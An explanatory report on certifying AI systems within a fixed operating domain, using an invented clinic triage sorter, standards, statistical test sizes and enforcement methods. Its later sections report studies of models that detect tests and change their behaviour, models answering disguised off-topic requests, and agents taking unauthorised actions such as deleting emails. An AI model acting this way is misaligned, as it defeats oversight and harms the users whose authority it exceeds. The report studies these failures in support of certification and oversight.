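# Certifying AI systems for a fixed operating domain: recording the limits, detecting use outside them, and suspending the certificate

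## What a certificate for an AI system covers

In certification, an independent body examines a product, service or organisation and states in writing that it meets requirements set beforehand. The practice developed around manufactured goods. Since 2023, standards bodies, testing companies and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have extended it to artificial intelligence.

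A certificate for an AI system covers a particular operating domain: the tasks, users, inputs, conditions, tools and degree of autonomy for which it is valid. Engineers of driverless cars call this the operational design domain. The certificate is limited in this way because it rests on tests of particular tasks, with particular kinds of input from particular people, and those tests are weak evidence about anything else. The certificate therefore needs a record of its limits. Somebody has to detect use outside them, and somebody has to decide when to suspend the certificate until the system is examined again.

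### Who certifies, and what the certificate promises

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, according to its *Conformity assessment*. ISO (2020) defines certification as third-party attestation. Attestation means issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that an object fulfils specified requirements. "Third-party" means that the issuer is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the object. A supplier that vouches for its own product makes a declaration, which is weaker than certification. A certification body issues certificates and can later restrict or end them. An accreditation body may vouch for the certification body's competence.

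There is less agreement on how independent the certification body must be. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) strictly defines a third-party auditor as one that has no contract with the organisation it audits. ISO requires only freedom from the other party's control or authority, and it refers to the issuing body's "client", so the body may have a paying customer. The difference matters because, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for bodies that certify products, the value of certification lies in the confidence it creates.

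A certificate attests only that a named object met named requirements, within what ISO calls the scope of attestation, on the evidence the certification body had when it decided. ISO adds that this assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The assurance is also no more reliable than the tests behind it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, place certification last of five layers, after laws, standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools. If a law requires fairness, someone has to define it, work out how to assess it and build the measuring tools before anyone can certify the result. Where one of those layers is missing, the certification body has to improvise. For example, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, no widely adopted standard fully addresses changes in performance when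 developers retrain an AI model or replace its underlying technology.

NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, contrasts voluntary certification, which could help buyers tell systems apart, with mandatory certification before release, which is a form of licensing. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for every AI system and reported concerns that licensing would favour established companies. If the law requires a certificate to use a system, suspending the certificate stops that use. Under a voluntary scheme, the holder loses something it could show customers but may be free to keep the system running.

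### Organisations and systems

Many certificates with "AI" in the name do not cover any AI system. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI through its policies, its objectives and the processes for meeting them. ISO (2023) describes it as a practical way of managing risk across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A companion standard from ISO (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. The AIQI Consortium notes that the certified organisation can be as small as one department. Even then, the certificate covers the department's management of AI.

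The Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals is of the same kind. The programme began in June 2026. Hospitals must demonstrate, among other things, data management, reduction of risk and bias, safety monitoring and staff training (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap*). The programme does not validate or certify individual products or tools (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

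A certificate of this sort can stay accurate even if the software changes completely. If a hospital replaced its AI tools, the certificate would still hold as long as the hospital kept its committees, records and training to the same standard. The certificate's scope is the departments or sites it covers. It does not depend on whether a given model reads messages from adults or from children, so it does not need to specify an operating domain.

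A certificate for an AI system covers the conditions of use as well as the system, because performance depends on both. If a model sorts 95 out of 100 adult patients' messages correctly, that result does not show how well it sorts children's messages. The requirements can also depend on the use. Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed fourteen specialists about certifying language software, and nine said that fairness depends on the use case. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument more generally. A test of a model alone leaves out who uses it, for what purpose, under what oversight and on which population, and these details determine which risks apply. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for a new kind of certification, so its low opinion of existing schemes calls for some caution, but this point does not depend on the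 proposal.

System certificates are new. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026), an American testing company, announced the first two certifications under UL 3115, its safety outline for AI-based products. They went to an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform called Omniconn. The EU's AI Act also provides for system certificates, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. A notified body, the Act's term for an authorised certification body, examines the provider's quality management and the technical documentation of the particular system. Its certificate must identify the system and give any conditions for validity. The notified body must also assess any change the provider plans that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. When the AIQI Consortium compiled its FAQ, it knew of no organisation that had become a notified body under the Act.

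Another scheme, AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps and use software tools. Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 assessments, explains in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that an assessment first settles which agents to examine, then tests them for invented facts, data leaks and unsafe use of tools, among other things. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is more sceptical. Zeltser notes that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to put forward. He also notes that AIUC itself writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. A properly written operating domain would tell buyers exactly which agent, model versions,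 tools and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser advises buyers to find this out themselves, since a vague scope usually means that the certificate misses what they will actually use.

### Three ways of leaving the operating domain

In an invented example, a company adapts a large language model to sort the messages that patients send to a clinic. The company is the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the clinic is the deployer, which uses it. A certification body tests the system and certifies it only to sort written English messages from the clinic's adult patients into three levels of urgency. The system may not reply to messages or book appointments. Nurses read the sorted messages and do the rest.

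Out-of-domain use is use for a task, user group or condition that the certificate does not cover. It occurs if the clinic starts running parents' messages about their children through the system. A parent might write that a child has had a fever for two days and isn't drinking much. The message may look ordinary, and the model has processed the same words many times in messages from adults, but the right level of urgency may be different for a child.

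An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained or tested, whether or not the certificate covers it. Suppose an adult patient pastes in two weeks of home blood-pressure readings, with English column headings but no sentences. The certificate covers this input because it is a written message in English from an adult patient, so the clinic has broken no condition. But if the training and test data contained only prose, the evidence behind the certificate doesn't show how well the system will sort this message.

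Capability-exceeding operation means running the system with tools, autonomy or abilities beyond the certified ones. For example, the clinic's IT staff connect the system to the appointment calendar, so that every message in the top category automatically gets a slot. The certificate still covers the patients and the messages, and every label may be correct. But a wrong label now moves somebody's appointment, when previously it meant that a nurse had to look at the message again.

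These cases can overlap. A message in Polish is outside the clinic's certificate, and it is also unlike the test data if all the test messages were in English. The cases still need separate names because no single check catches them all. A filter for strange inputs would probably stop the table of blood-pressure readings but let through the message about the child's fever. A test of sorting accuracy could give the same score before and after the system was connected to the calendar, so only a check of its tools and permissions would reveal that change.

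### Why a general-purpose language model is harder to certify

The way a single-purpose device is built enforces part of its operating domain. A blood-glucose meter reads a drop of blood on a test strip and can't be made to read an X-ray. People can misuse it, for instance with an expired strip, but it has few likely misuses. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, takes almost any text and returns text, so the model underneath the clinic's sorter could also draft a reply, translate a leaflet or suggest a dose. Only its instructions, any further training and the software around it restrict it to sorting, and people can change all of these.

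Limiting the output to three labels is only a limited safeguard. Unless the provider adds a way to decline, the system must give one of those labels to every message it receives, including one about a child's fever or a supplier's invoice. On the nurse's screen, "routine" looks the same on a message the system should never have received as it does on an adult's request for a repeat prescription. A meter with the wrong strip may show an error code, but the sorter produces its usual form of output even outside its domain. That output is sometimes right, which gives staff a reason to keep using the system there.

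No test set covers all possible text, but the certification body can test a bounded domain and rely on the provider and the deployer to keep the system within it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that the most capable models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may overstate how well the system performs in use.

### The cycle, and how much of it exists

A full scheme would run as a cycle. The certification body records the operating domain in the certificate, and the provider and deployer enforce it with input filters, access rights and limits on tools. A tester periodically checks the deployed system with reference prompts, a fixed and labelled set of test inputs drawn from the operating domain. For the clinic, these might be several hundred messages from adult patients, each with an urgency rating that clinicians have already agreed. The share that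 the system classifies correctly is its reference accuracy. If that share drops too far, or if the logs contain children's messages or show a connection to the calendar, the tester or the deployer raises a domain-mismatch flag, a recorded warning that the system or its use no longer matches the certified operating domain. If flags are repeated or serious, the certification body can remove part of the operating domain (restriction), pause the whole certificate (suspension) or end it (withdrawal). Whether a restricted or suspended certificate is restored then depends on a re-audit, meaning a new assessment.

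No published scheme appears to combine all these steps, though several are ordinary certification practice. ISO's vocabulary defines scope, surveillance, suspension, withdrawal and restoration, although it uses "suspension" for a temporary restriction of all or part of the scope. The EU has rules for suspending AI certificates, and vehicle regulators have used similar powers, as California's did with driverless cars. Tools for filtering inputs and monitoring live systems also exist, and they don't require a certificate.

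AIUC-1 comes closest to full coverage. Zeltser reports quarterly technical retests between annual audits, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for an outside evaluation, at least every three months, of the system's robustness to out-of-scope outputs. That evaluation concerns whether an agent strays from its job, while reference accuracy measures how well a system does the job, so a system could pass on one and fail on the other.

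The connections between the steps are still only proposals. They include certificates that software can read and compare with the system's current use, and fixed rules under which a failed reference test raises a flag and repeated flags lead to suspension. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the United States has no general requirement for deployers to monitor their systems against the conditions of approval. An American clinic could therefore send children's messages through the sorter for months without any general duty to check for such use.

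## Writing the operating domain into the certificate

Checking the clinic for such use requires a written operating domain. "English messages from adult patients" is a start, but a nurse, an auditor and a computer program could each interpret it differently. Engineers, lawmakers and testing companies have developed several ways to write down a domain. Some describe the conditions of use, while others start from a test or recorded data. A good certificate would combine several of these methods.

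### Conditions and purposes

Makers of automated vehicles have the most developed method, which is a list of conditions. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) defines a hierarchical vocabulary for operating conditions and a format for using it. The three main branches are scenery, such as roads and lanes; environmental conditions, such as rain and fog; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. The standard draws on *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification also known as PAS 1883 from the British standards body, BSI. BSI withdrew that text in March 2025, and its *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) now serves as a guide to the ISO standard, with more examples.

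*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample list of conditions that includes roads in Sweden, traffic on the right and lanes 2.8 metres wide. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) breaks lists into statements that each pair one attribute with one value, such as "road type = motorway". Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, so a computer can check it if given the relevant facts. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring these conditions or the basic procedures for testing them.

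Part of the clinic's domain fits this pattern. The patient's age is a number in the clinic's records, and software can usually recognise English. But the vehicle vocabulary has no terms for sorting messages, so the certification body would have to devise its own. No sensor or database field records some of the most important conditions, such as whether patients are writing about their own health.

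The EU's AI Act starts from a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials help define that purpose. If the sorter's brochure offers help "for the whole family" while its technical file covers only adults, the provider has described two different domains. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A busy receptionist forwarding a parent's message would be a clear example.

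For language software, an intended purpose defines the operating domain better than a list of physical conditions does, because the task is what a deployer can most easily change. But the provider writes the purpose in prose, and the definition doesn't require the provider to explain how a tester should choose examples of the intended use. Without that explanation, an accuracy figure has no clear meaning.

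### Domains that a tester can sample

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has tried to fill that gap. It began work with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019 and presented its audit catalogue for machine learning in 2021. The current version is based on a principle from *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler and colleagues, 2023). Under this principle, a certificate needs a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test of those requirements on examples drawn independently from the domain.

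*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) divides the domain definition into three parts. The provider describes how the data arise and where the system operates, then the technical requirements for the inputs, and finally the procedure for drawing test examples. With all three, an outsider can repeat the test and interpret the score.

Their example is a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the system could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester instead draws equal numbers of each colour, a system that scores 80% must have judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. The clinic has the same problem. If nine messages in ten are routine, a sorter that labels everything "routine" scores about 90% on a random sample and misses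 every urgent patient.

Sample size matters too. Suppose the certificate requires accuracy above 90% and the system gets 94% of the test examples right. With 100 examples, a system whose true accuracy was only 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the system meets the requirement. With 200 examples, that chance falls to about 3%, below the usual 5% limit. Schweighofer and colleagues use this calculation to show why a provider can't just compare the score with the minimum.

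Their audits also found poor domain definitions. One typical mistake was to train and test a system only on data from German-speaking countries when customers across Europe were going to use it. Another was to leave out the technical details of how the data were recorded. Even a careful definition is usually a text, which people can interpret differently. Schweighofer and colleagues rely on the reading of an "average informed user", a standard taken from legal practice. This standard is a sensible way to settle disputes, but it doesn't help a program decide whether to accept a message.

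The scheme was not accredited when Schweighofer and colleagues described it, and *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that outside auditors can't use the catalogue because TÜV AUSTRIA doesn't publish it. According to its *Trusted AI* page, TÜV AUSTRIA certifies only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A general-purpose language model learns much of what it can do in other ways, but the testing method would still suit the clinic's sorter, since clinicians can mark each of its labels right or wrong.

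Sometimes nobody knows enough to write the definition, for example when many conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive it from records of past operation. Each recorded condition becomes a point with numerical coordinates, such as altitude and speed. Around every point the method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines them:

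α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

A new condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The engineers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bells until α at those examples falls below a separate, lower limit.

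Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. At the chosen threshold, however, it accepted only 59% of the valid vertical conditions and 46% of the horizontal ones, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. A simpler method, which draws a tight boundary around all the points, accepted 55% of the test points from a region that the engineers had deliberately excluded, compared with 4% for the new method and 0.6% once the new method had examples from that region.

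A domain of this kind describes where the system has operated, and some of that operation may have been unsafe. If the clinic's receptionists had forwarded parents' messages for a year, a domain derived from the logs would include those messages. Christensen and colleagues accept this limitation and present the method as a supplement to expert judgement. The method also needs numerical coordinates, which are hard to derive from a patient's message. For the clinic, the logs would be more useful as a check on the written domain, since they might reveal kinds of message that its writers forgot.

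### Setting an acceptable failure rate

None of these methods determines how much error is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, before any testing begins. Engineers can't derive δ from the system. Levy and Perl compare choosing it to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate in return for mobility.

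ε is narrower than an operating domain in the usual sense. In the method itself it describes the variations around an input that the system must withstand, such as sensor noise or changes in formatting and phrasing. For the clinic, ε might cover typing errors and different ways of describing the same cough. The certificate would still need a separate entry to exclude children.

The test uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA generates many random variations of one input and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often a variation would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen inputs from a category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average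 is likely to be from the true average for the category.

For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Levy and Perl write that a developer can use this to calculate in advance the sample needed for a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They don't give the answer, but it is easy to work out. In the best case the tester observes no failures, so t can be as large as δ. Setting exp(−2nδ²) equal to 0.01 gives:

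n = ln(100) / (2δ²) = 4.605 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a thousand tests a second, that would take about 73 million years.

A tester who counts simple passes and failures can use a much better bound. If the true failure rate is δ or higher, the chance of n passes in a row is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹

The same equipment would finish in 53 days, but a single failure would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion tests. Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many tests as the zero-failure bound because it does not account for how little rare failures vary from sample to sample. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative, but it is unusable for a target this small.

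The clinic could set a more modest target and show, again at 99% confidence, that fewer than one label in a hundred is wrong. This requires 459 messages under the zero-failure bound and about 23,000 under Hoeffding's inequality. Even the smaller test is strict, because a sorter that averages one error in 200 messages would label all 459 correctly only about one time in ten.

Levy and Perl take the one-in-a-billion figure from aviation, where it applies to each hour of operation, but their test measures failures per altered input. If a car's camera processes 30 images a second and every wrong image counts as a failure, one failure in a billion hours means roughly one in 10¹⁴ images. The test also starts only from inputs that the model classifies correctly, so it leaves out any message that the sorter gets wrong in the patient's original wording.

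When testers introduce random typing errors into a language model's input, the confidence scores often fail the check for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates may still be good. In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, they came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. Levy and Perl suggest changing ε until the scores are normally distributed again, for instance by replacing words with similar ones instead of altering single letters. That would make the certificate statistically valid, but it would no longer cover the typing errors that patients make. The paper's main example, an emergency braking system, illustrates the procedure but includes no measurements. Its most useful proposal for the clinic is that somebody other than the provider should publicly state the acceptable error rate before the test.

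### Why the scope must state exclusions

A list of permitted uses doesn't settle whether the uses it omits are allowed. OpenODD, a format for vehicle domains from the standards association ASAM, offers two rules for omissions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that anything the author doesn't specify is outside the domain under the restrictive rule and inside it under the permissive rule. Under the permissive rule, a certificate that omitted appointments would allow the clinic's sorter to book them. A certificate should therefore state which rule applies. For a general-purpose model, only the restrictive rule makes sense, because nobody can list everything such a model might do.

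Exclusions are still needed under the restrictive rule. Suppose a mother who is a patient of the clinic writes in English about her son's fever. Taken literally, the permitted uses cover her message because it is in English and comes from an adult patient. The certification body meant to leave such messages out, and only an explicit exclusion makes that clear. The exclusion also gives the provider a specific case to block and the tester one to try. In the formal language for vehicle domains, an exclusion is a statement with "not" in front of it.

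Default values can hide the same kind of gap. Skoglund and colleagues' template fills in many entries automatically, but it has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so the author has to choose. The clinic's template should likewise have no default for the patient's age. If the default were "all ages", a hurried author could certify the sorter for children by leaving the field unchanged.

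The record should also state how to handle cases at the boundary. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) reports scores for 34 public instruction files for AI coding agents. A file earned full marks for scope only if it stated what was out of scope and how the agent should handle a borderline task. The average scope score was 0.60 out of 1. This figure is rough because three language models did the scoring, and some were much more generous than others. Instruction files aren't certificates, but the result suggests that people who write instructions for AI systems often don't fully specify the boundary.

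### From a document to a signed record

Aviation holds specifications to a stricter standard. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must link every requirement to a test and every piece of code to a requirement. Code that serves no stated requirement counts as a fault even if it works. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) argues that documents governing AI systems should meet a similar standard. For the clinic, this would mean linking each entry in the domain to the test messages that support it. If the certificate covered patients over 80 and the test contained none, an auditor would see the gap immediately.

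A related standard, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use to build and check aircraft software. If a developer moves an approved tool to a new environment, the approval lapses unless the developer shows that the new environment is equivalent. A certificate for an AI system could likewise lapse after a change unless the provider or deployer shows that the change makes no difference. Zietsman found that none of the 34 instruction files stated when it would stop being valid.

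One objection is that aviation's method doesn't fit neural networks, because engineers can trace conventional code back to its requirements, but a trained model's behaviour has only a statistical link to them. Zietsman replies that the governing document is a fixed text, so an auditor can check whether it is complete however the model behaves. This is sound, and a complete document gives an auditor something to check against, but as Zietsman concedes, it doesn't make the system obey. Zietsman also designed the scoring method that revealed the gaps, so the results aren't independent evidence.

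The safety case for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, depends on assumptions about the sensors and about how other aircraft behave. If those assumptions fail, the safety case no longer holds, even if the software hasn't changed and no expiry date has passed. The clinic's record should therefore list its assumptions as well as its expiry dates.

To make such a record machine-readable, its writer puts each condition in a named field with permitted values, such as "language: English" or "minimum age: 18". Skoglund and colleagues do this for vehicles in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template rejects a lane width outside the permitted range and exports the domain as JSON, a common data format. They also require that reviewers can read the record, that nobody can corrupt it unnoticed and that each entry has a traceable origin. A certificate needs a record that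 people can read, since they have to approve it and argue about it.

The most detailed proposal for adding signatures and dates is Schrock (2026), in *Portable Agent Qualification Statements for Consequential Actions*. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it has no official standing. This one is from July 2026 and lapses in January 2027. Schrock says that it doesn't define a certification business, but its parts would suit a certificate well:

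- A manifest identifies the exact system tested: its code, model, prompt, tools and relevant settings. The draft identifies them by digests, short codes that change when the underlying file changes, or by other fixed identifiers.
- A campaign record holds the complete test results. If someone leaves out a failed test, its digest changes and the qualification becomes invalid.
- A signed statement links that system and those tests to a policy and to an "assignment", the draft's term for the job in question. It carries an issue date, an expiry date and a result of either qualified or not qualified.
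- A separate chain of signed status entries shows whether the statement still holds.

The status has to be separate from the signed statement because editing the statement would break its signature. The certification body can suspend a certificate by adding a status entry instead of changing the original. Before the system acts, a program checks that the running system exactly matches the manifest, that the request falls within the assignment and that the status is current. If any of this information is missing or out of date, the check fails. Passing the check doesn't authorise the action; that is decided separately.

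The draft requires a check that each request is in scope but leaves the vocabulary for describing assignments to whoever relies on the statement. This is an important gap. A program can compare "adult" with "adult" once both labels exist, but it still needs some way to decide whether a message concerns an adult, and neither a signature nor a digest can help with that. The only implementation that Schrock reports comes from the same team, so there is little evidence yet of how well the format works between organisations.

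### The clinic's record, field by field

The record below combines these parts for the invented clinic. The restrictive rule applies, so anything the record doesn't permit is outside the domain.

| Field | Entry | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| System | Message sorter 2.3, with digests of the model, instructions, software and tool list | If another company hosts the model, it may change the model without changing the name |
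| Deployer | This clinic, at one site | Nothing |
| Task | Label each message urgent, soon or routine, following the clinic's triage guide | Clinicians may disagree about borderline cases |
| Patients | Registered patients aged 18 or over, writing about their own health | Messages about both the patient and somebody else |
| Inputs | Written English sent through the clinic's website, including pasted tables | How much of another language a message may contain |
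| Conditions | A nurse reads every message on the day it arrives | How carefully the nurse reads it |
| Tools | Read a new message and write its label | Nothing |
| Autonomy | The label is advice, and the nurse decides | Whether nurses question the labels in practice |
| Exclusions | Messages about anyone under 18; other languages; images and recordings; replying; booking | Messages that don't give the age of the person concerned |
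| At the boundary | Leave the message unsorted and send it to a nurse | Who or what recognises a borderline message |
| Test sample | 200 messages at each urgency level, drawn at random from the past year | Whether one year contains enough rare emergencies |
| Minimum performance | Accuracy above 90% at each level, which requires at least 188 correct labels out of 200 | How much worse "routine" is than "soon" as a label for an urgent message |
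| Assumptions | The patients, the website and the triage guide remain broadly the same | "Broadly" |
| Changes | Any change to the model, instructions or tools requires a new assessment | Whether correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions counts |
| Dates | Issued 1 December 2026; expires 30 November 2027 | Whether a year is too long |
| Status | Web address of the current signed status, which the software checks daily | A suspension may take up to a day to have effect |
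| Signature | The certification body's, covering every field above | Nothing |

The tool digests and the autonomy limit are mainly useful for detecting when a system operates with capabilities beyond those certified. The status entry would point to a public register of suspended and withdrawn certificates. Software can easily check most of these fields, along with the dates and the signature.

The certification body could tighten some vague entries. It could replace "broadly the same" with a limit on how far the patients' average age may shift, and set a separate maximum for urgent messages that the sorter labels routine. It could also approve spelling corrections in advance, as Schrock permits if the original policy covers the exact change. Each of these makes the record longer but gives an auditor something definite to check.

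The entry for patients is harder to fix. The clinic's website has the account holder's age, so it can block a child's account, but the account doesn't show when a 35-year-old patient is writing about her son. The clinic could add a compulsory question, "Is this message about your own health?", and send every "no" straight to a nurse. Some parents would still click "yes" out of habit, and some patients would ask about their own cough and their child's fever in the same message.

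## Keeping a system inside its operating domain

Since some parents will click "yes" without thinking, a written record can't keep the clinic's sorter inside its domain, so the provider and the clinic also have to enforce the limits. Their options, from weakest to strongest, are to instruct staff and patients, instruct the model, filter messages by topic, limit the tools and data the system can reach, and put a mathematical bound on what it can output. Instructions work only if people or models follow them. Tool limits and output bounds don't depend on anyone's cooperation, but each covers only part of the domain.

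### Instructions to people and to the model

Instructions to users take little effort. The clinic can put "adults only" above the message box and tell receptionists not to forward parents' messages. This makes it clear who is at fault when a receptionist forwards one anyway, but the sorter still receives the message.

The deployer can also set out the model's job in a system prompt, a text the model receives before every user's message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to their system prompts. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, supplied a safe reply for off-topic requests and gave examples. In the English tests, each assistant received 50 valid questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. It also received versions of the exam questions that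 another model had rewritten to look like requests in the assistant's field.

| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
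| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A high refusal rate on off-topic questions means little without the acceptance rate on valid ones. Mistral refused almost every plain off-topic question, but also more than a quarter of the valid ones. Models from the same company can also differ enormously, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

Small changes had large effects that varied between models. After each question, Lei and colleagues added a reminder for the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of valid ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of valid questions, up from 3%. Letting a model reason before it answered cut refusals of disguised questions from 17% to 4% in one Qwen-3 model but raised them from 24% to 93% in another of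 nearly the same size. The clinic's record already requires a new assessment after any change to the instructions, and these results suggest that it should also require one after changes to settings.

One failure also made others more likely. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused 53% of plain ones, down from 99.6%. The clinic can avoid this by starting a new conversation for every message.

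Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table. The exam questions were also far from each assistant's subject, whereas a message about a child's fever is very close to the sorter's. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests that were partly allowed and partly forbidden. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. The chatbot may describe the products but not give personal medical advice, so it has to answer only part of the question.

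One study used 30 invented companies, with 882 rules between them, and 900 requests. Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved a single rule, and on 16% to 49% when the same rules applied together. Across all nine models tested, GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate on requests that combined rules, at 15.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 49.3%. The most common error was giving out information before making a check that the rules required. The chatbots of the American cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook got 44 of 90 similar requests wrong.

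These rates probably overstate the errors to expect in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues chose requests that were likely to expose failures. When they had a model write test requests directly from the rules, without that targeting, the error rate on two models was only 4%. However, their automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found. Mixed requests, which involve more than one rule, made up 47.6% of 1,000 real exchanges with working chatbots, and errors were about three times as frequent in them. At the clinic, a mixed request is a single message in which a patient describes her own cough and her son's fever. The system prompt should tell the sorter to leave that message for a nurse, but these results suggest that the sorter will sometimes process it anyway.

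### Filters on topics

A topic filter is a separate program that checks each message before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user. If the text is out of scope, the filter blocks it or sends it elsewhere. Because the filter is separate, wording that makes the main model ignore its instructions may not get past the filter. The clinic can also test and replace the filter without changing the sorter.

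A simple filter for the clinic might look for "my son", "my daughter" or a child's age and send any match to a nurse. It would stop many parents' messages, but it would also stop "My son has just left for university and I can't sleep", in which an adult is writing about her own health. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) contains a benchmark built around this difficulty. It has 225 requests to check against an organisation's written prohibitions, and some of the permitted ones closely resemble violations. For example, one user wants to store all their working files, "but only temporarily", and a filter must take that last phrase into account to classify the request correctly.

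Many filters reveal little about why they rejected a message, which makes their mistakes hard to correct. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) therefore investigates whether a model's internal activity while processing a request can show whether the request is in scope. Any filter makes errors, as do the detectors for unusual inputs that it may rely on. Someone trying to get past a filter can also keep rewording a request until one version succeeds, so a low error rate on ordinary messages is weak evidence that the filter will stop deliberate misuse.

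### Limits on tools and data

Taking away a system's means of doing something is safer than forbidding it. If the sorter has no password for the appointment calendar, no message can make it book an appointment. Limits on data, such as blocking messages from children's accounts, work the same way.

The case for such limits is strong because AI agents often exceed their instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of this and developed them into 286 test tasks. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The test environment allowed such actions by design, so only the agent's own behaviour could keep it within its instructions.

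Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning and with three kinds of agent software, produced 6,864 runs. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of them. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5% of its runs, and the worst, which used GLM 5.3, in 26.6%. The overall rate was about the same at the low reasoning setting (19.3%) as at the high one (19.1%). Completing the task was not evidence that an agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1% of the completed runs also included an unauthorised action.

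In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. This is only a correlation, since agents may be more likely to ask in runs where they are already being careful. The rate also varied with the agent framework. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the frameworks and 19% with the third.

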